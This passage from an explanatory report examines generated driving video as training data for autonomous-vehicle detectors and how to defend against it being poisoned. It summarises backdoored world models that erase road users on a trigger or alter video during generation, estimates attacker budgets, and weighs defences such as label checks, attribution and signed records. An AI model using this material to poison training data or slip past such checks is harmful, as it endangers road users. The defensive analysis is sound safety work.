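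*Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that attacked UniAD) starts from recordings made by fixed sensors around a city intersection. Its system, AnyR2V, merges successive lidar scans into a 3D model of the street and its moving objects, then renders the model from the position of a passing car. A video model fills the gaps where the roadside sensors recorded nothing. AnyR2V also converts the bounding boxes from the roadside data into the car's coordinates, so one recording can provide labelled video from several cars' viewpoints.

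The team added different amounts of this video to recordings from a real car and tested three detectors on other recordings from the same intersection. These are their mAP scores, averaged over six classes:

| Generated frames added, relative to recorded ones | BEVFormer | StreamPETR | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| 10% | 44.6 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| 20% | 46.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
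| 50% | 47.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 60% | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| 100% | 45.8 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

All three detectors did best at 50 per cent, when generated frames made up a third of the combined set. At 100 per cent, BEVFormer was 2.0 points below its best score, CAPE was 1.5 points below and StreamPETR was only 0.2 points below. The best share is uncertain, because CAPE lost 2.2 points between 50 and 60 per cent and then regained 0.7 by 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, no real-only run with the same number of training steps, no NDS and no planning test.

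Detection also got worse for some classes, although the average improved. At 50 per cent, BEVFormer's AP rose by 12.3 points for motorcycles, 7.0 for bicycles and 6.0 for barriers. These gains alone would have raised the six-class mAP by 4.2 points, but it rose by only 3.3, so AP for cars, buses and pedestrians must have fallen by an average of about 1.8 points, even though nobody had tampered with the video.

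### What developers disclose

NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware and software to carmakers, publishes the most detail on its use of generated data. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) generated seven clips for each recorded one, varying the weather and time of day. In each epoch, they used a random selection of the generated clips, either half as many as the recorded clips or an equal number.

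NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* scored camera detectors with LET-APL, a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance but deducts points for it. With 20,000 of NVIDIA's own recorded clips, the score rose from 0.307 for real data alone to 0.320 at the lower ratio of generated to real data and 0.328 at the higher one. With recordings from Waymo's public dataset, it rose from 0.446 to 0.459, then fell to 0.439, below the real-only baseline. A test with several cameras showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.221, 0.228 and 0.219. The paper's project page leaves out both mixed results.

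More clips per epoch also mean more training steps. In a separate test on lane detection, Ren and colleagues used ordinary image filters at the same ratios. The filters gave 41 to 50 per cent of the F1 gain from generated video on NVIDIA's recordings, and 70 to 90 per cent on Waymo's. The team doesn't report this comparison for object detection.

Other developers can train on these clips without making any themselves. NVIDIA (2025) offered 40,000 of them for download, and an earlier project page from NVIDIA describes a public set of 79,880. NVIDIA also names the trucking company Plus and the software company Oxa as users of its Cosmos models. TIER IV, a developer of driving software, uses a Cosmos model to redraw simulator video. *Synthetic camera data generation for autonomous driving detection models* (Tsutake, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, reports that the company found the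 redrawn video suitable for training detectors, but gives no scores.

Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates camera and lidar data, including scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The company presents it as a simulator for preparing and testing its driving software. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the software trains on these worlds. Waymo's post doesn't specify whether the generated frames train its detectors or what share of the training data they make up. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the post contains no benchmark results.

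### From 3 per cent to half the training set

Expanding the nuScenes training set by 50 per cent with generated data would add about 14,000 keyframes, nearly 18 times as many as Guo and colleagues used. An attacker could match the amount in their experiment by altering 800 of these keyframes, less than 6 per cent of the generated data.

Harm may not grow in proportion to the share of altered frames, so multiplying the reported loss of about one mAP point by 18 isn't a sound way to estimate the harm if every generated frame were altered. Harm could level off as the detector learns to ignore a repeated fault, or grow faster than the share if false labels begin to outnumber true ones for a rare class. Guo and colleagues tested only one amount, and the experiments with BadDreamer, 3D shapes and image generators didn't train a 3D detector on tampered driving video. None of this work therefore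 measures the harm at a share of a third or a half.

### Realism scores and reviewers

Realism scores such as FID and FVD are the easiest check to run. They can help detect blur or a generator that has broken down, but they are computed without the labels.

Jeong and colleagues found new evidence of this limit when they generated the nuScenes validation scenes with several systems and tested UniAD, which was trained on recordings, on the resulting video. DiST-4D's video had the best FVD, 22.6, and UniAD's mAP on it was 15.6. FrozenDrive's FVD was much worse, at 136.8, but UniAD's mAP on its video was 21.9. A developer who chose between them by FVD alone would have picked the video on which UniAD performed worse.

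People can recognise faults that no score was designed to detect, but they are slow. If 6 per cent of clips are altered and a reviewer recognises half of the altered clips they see, reviewing a random sample of 50 has about a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If an attacker altered only one clip in 1,000, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent. Sampling is therefore more useful against widespread damage than against a backdoor that needs few examples.

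A language model that can interpret video can review every clip. Ren and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model of this kind, to look for faults such as vanishing objects, distorted shapes and sudden jumps, and discarded the 3 per cent of clips it flagged. They don't report how many faulty clips it missed or how many good ones it rejected, so the 3 per cent could reflect either good video or a lenient filter. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 flagged far fewer attacks than people did. Qwen's instructions also covered only the video, not the boxes, so it couldn't check whether an object was missing from the start.

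Guo and colleagues propose a checker that would assess appearance, changes over time, physics and compliance with policy. They don't include agreement with the labels either, although altered video is most likely to harm a detector through false labels.

### Comparing an independent detector with the labels

A developer can check whether generated frames match their labels by taking a detector trained only on trusted recordings and running it on each frame. A program pairs the detector's boxes with the stored labels, for example wherever their centres are within 2 metres. A label without a detection may mark a vanished object, and a detection without a label may mark an added one. A pair with different classes may mean that an object has changed type, for instance from a bus to a truck. Running the detector takes much less computation than training another one, but someone has to examine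 the mismatches.

There would be many mismatches even without an attack. UniAD scored 38.0 mAP on the recorded validation scenes and 21.9 on FrozenDrive's versions, the best result among the eight generators compared. The gap varied widely between classes:

| Class | AP on recordings | AP on FrozenDrive's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| Car | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| Truck | 32.0 | 8.6 |
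| Bicycle | 36.1 | 9.2 |
| Construction vehicle | 11.4 | 0.7 |

An unmatched cone is therefore worth checking, but for a construction vehicle the lack of a match is very weak evidence of a problem. Distance matters too, because a detector that often misses distant cars is still unlikely to miss a clear, nearby one unless something is wrong with the image. Developers could set a separate threshold for each class and distance, based on how often the detector misses such objects in video from a trusted copy of the generator.

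The checker may share the weaknesses of the detector it is meant to protect. If both were trained on the same recordings, both may be poor at finding half-hidden cyclists, and the checker couldn't reliably confirm that a generated clip contains one. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of the altered clips would together miss only 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they missed the same clips. A checker with a different design, trained on recordings from other cities, should reduce this overlap but may not eliminate it.

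Discarding every frame where the checker disagrees with the labels could also defeat the purpose of generated data. It would remove many of the rare and difficult objects that developers most want and leave the ones the checker already finds easily.

Zhang and colleagues compared generated frames with recordings from the same camera position by running the same depth and segmentation programs on both. The segmentation program, which assigns a class such as road or vehicle to every pixel, gave the same class for 63.9 per cent of pixels. This was far better than the six reconstruction methods they tested, but over a third of the pixels still differed in video that nobody had attacked. The comparison also needs a recording from the same position, and none exists for the other cars' viewpoints that AnyR2V generates for training.

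### Consistency over time and between cameras

Objects should keep their shape and move plausibly from frame to frame, and images from neighbouring cameras should be consistent where their views overlap. A tracker can detect a van that disappears in the middle of an open road. Comparing the first and last frames may also reveal a bus that gradually becomes a truck, which comparing successive frames could miss because each change is small. These checks need no labels and can run automatically.

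Consistent video can still be wrong. Jeong and colleagues measured how well objects kept the same appearance across frames and how well the generated lanes matched the map. MagicDrive-V2 had the most consistent objects of the four systems, at 0.797 (higher is better), but the worst lane match, at 26.7 per cent. FrozenDrive scored 0.772 for consistency and 33.6 per cent for lanes. If a tampered generator moves a lane or turns a light red in every frame and every camera, a consistency check will not detect the change.

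### Retraining without each batch

The most direct test of harm is to train the detector with and without a batch of generated data and compare the validation scores. This reveals any fault that affects those scores, including one that nobody thought to look for, but a backdoor usually doesn't affect them.

The main obstacle is the number of training runs required. Suppose an attacker has spread 800 altered frames evenly among a developer's ten generated batches. If the 1.1-point loss in mAP with DriveDreamer were real and divided equally, each batch would account for 0.11 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the developer would need about 60 runs per setting to detect a loss that small, or 660 runs for the full set and the ten sets that each leave out one batch. Removing half the batches at a time would take fewer runs, but might still require several rounds.

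The developer would also need a control run with trusted generated data, because a larger share of generated data can lower scores even without tampering. BEVFormer lost 1.9 points when Zhang and colleagues increased the share of untampered generated data from 50 to 60 per cent. That loss is larger than either mAP loss that Guo and colleagues attribute to altered video.

### Tracing errors and searching for triggers

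Data attribution starts from a known error and estimates which training examples contributed to it, without retraining. Suppose the finished detector reports a van on an empty road. Let L(e) be the loss on this error and L(z) the loss on a training example z. One training step on z, with learning rate η, changes L(e) by approximately

ΔL(e) ≈ −η · ∇L(e) · ∇L(z)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the detector's parameters. A positive result means that training on z made the error worse. A program can compute this for every training frame at several saved stages of training, add up the results and show a person the frames with the highest totals. If many of them come from the same generator, the developer has a lead.

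The estimate is approximate because it ignores how each step affects later ones. If the harm is spread over thousands of frames, there may be no single frame with a high total. The developer also needs an error to start from, and a hidden backdoor doesn't cause one until its trigger appears. Guo and colleagues didn't try attribution on their altered frames, so their experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

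Backdoor detection tries to find the trigger itself. Some methods group training examples by the network's internal features and look for a small, unusual group. Others search a finished model for a pattern that makes it fail on many different inputs. Both could work less well in the crowded scenes that Parsons and Li thought would hide a lidar trigger. Neither suits PhysCond-WMA's video, which contains wrong objects and movements but no trigger.

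The generator may be easier to test than the detector. A developer could look for a fault like BadDreamer's by inserting many kinds of road user into recorded clips and counting how often each disappears from the generated future. BadDreamer also erased some blue riders and yellow bicycles, so a tester might notice more disappearances before trying the exact trigger. But the number of possible triggers is enormous, and a clean result wouldn't rule out an untested one.

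### Signed records of data and model weights

Signed records show where a file came from and whether it has changed. A supplier computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The developer computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. This takes little computing time and, unlike checks that depend on a threshold, gives a definite result.

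A signature can reveal that someone swapped the weights during delivery or edited the clips afterwards, but not that a file was already poisoned when the supplier signed it. PhysCond-WMA could also leave the weights, map and box files unchanged, because it adds its corrections while the generator is running.

For that case, a record should include the software version, the random starting noise and all the inputs for each clip. The developer could then regenerate a sample of clips on a trusted computer and compare the results. Small numerical differences between machines are normal, but they shouldn't turn a bus into a truck. This check would reveal tampering during generation but not poisoned weights, because the generator would produce the same fault again.

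The records would have to cover more than one supplier. Besides the generator, Ren and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the text requests and another to filter the clips. They can also start from dashcam videos found online and use a further model to estimate the map and boxes. A signature could confirm which video the developer downloaded, but not that its uploader was honest.

### A van that vanishes

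Suppose a recorded van stands 20 metres ahead in all eight keyframes of a clip, and its box stays in the labels. In one altered version, the van disappears after the fourth frame. In another, the generator never draws it. The expected results below follow from how each check works, not from an experiment:

| Check | Van disappears halfway | Van never appears |
|---|---|---|
| FID or FVD | hardly changes | hardly changes |
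| Review of the video alone | a person would probably see it; a language model might not | nothing looks wrong |
| Independent detector against labels | four boxes without a match | eight boxes without a match |
| Consistency over time | the van's track ends abruptly | no break to find |
| Retraining without the batch | one clip has too little effect | one clip has too little effect |
| Data attribution | possible once the detector reports a van that isn't there | the same |
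| Signed records | valid if the fault arose before signing | the same |
| Generating the clip again | exposes interference during generation, but not poisoned weights | the same |

Only the comparison with labels and the repeated generation are likely to expose the second version before training. The comparison works well here because a van at 20 metres is large and a good detector would rarely miss it eight times in a row. Eight misses would not be unusual if the van were 60 metres away and half hidden by a bus.

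Reviewers could also do much better if they saw the boxes drawn on the video, because they would only have to decide whether each box contains a van. The detector could select the boxes that don't match its own output, so that reviewers spend their time on those. They would still have to allow for boxes that are empty for a harmless reason, such as a lorry passing in front of the van.

### Standards for training data

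ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. The contents list in iTeh's preview of the document includes a chapter on data, with sections on the life cycle of datasets and on analysing their safety. LHPES, an engineering consultancy, interprets the specification as requiring version control and traceability for every dataset. Those records would help a developer trace when a bad batch entered the training set and which detectors trained on it, but they wouldn't show that the batch was bad.

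The generator may fall outside the specification. According to scope notes from Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2024), the specification doesn't cover the development of AI elements that aren't part of the vehicle, and it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A driving world model that only produces training video seems to fit both descriptions, although the chapter on data would still apply to the video. The notes allow developers to use the specification as a reference for AI elements outside the vehicle where their field has no guidance of its own. ISS lists the specification as due for revision.
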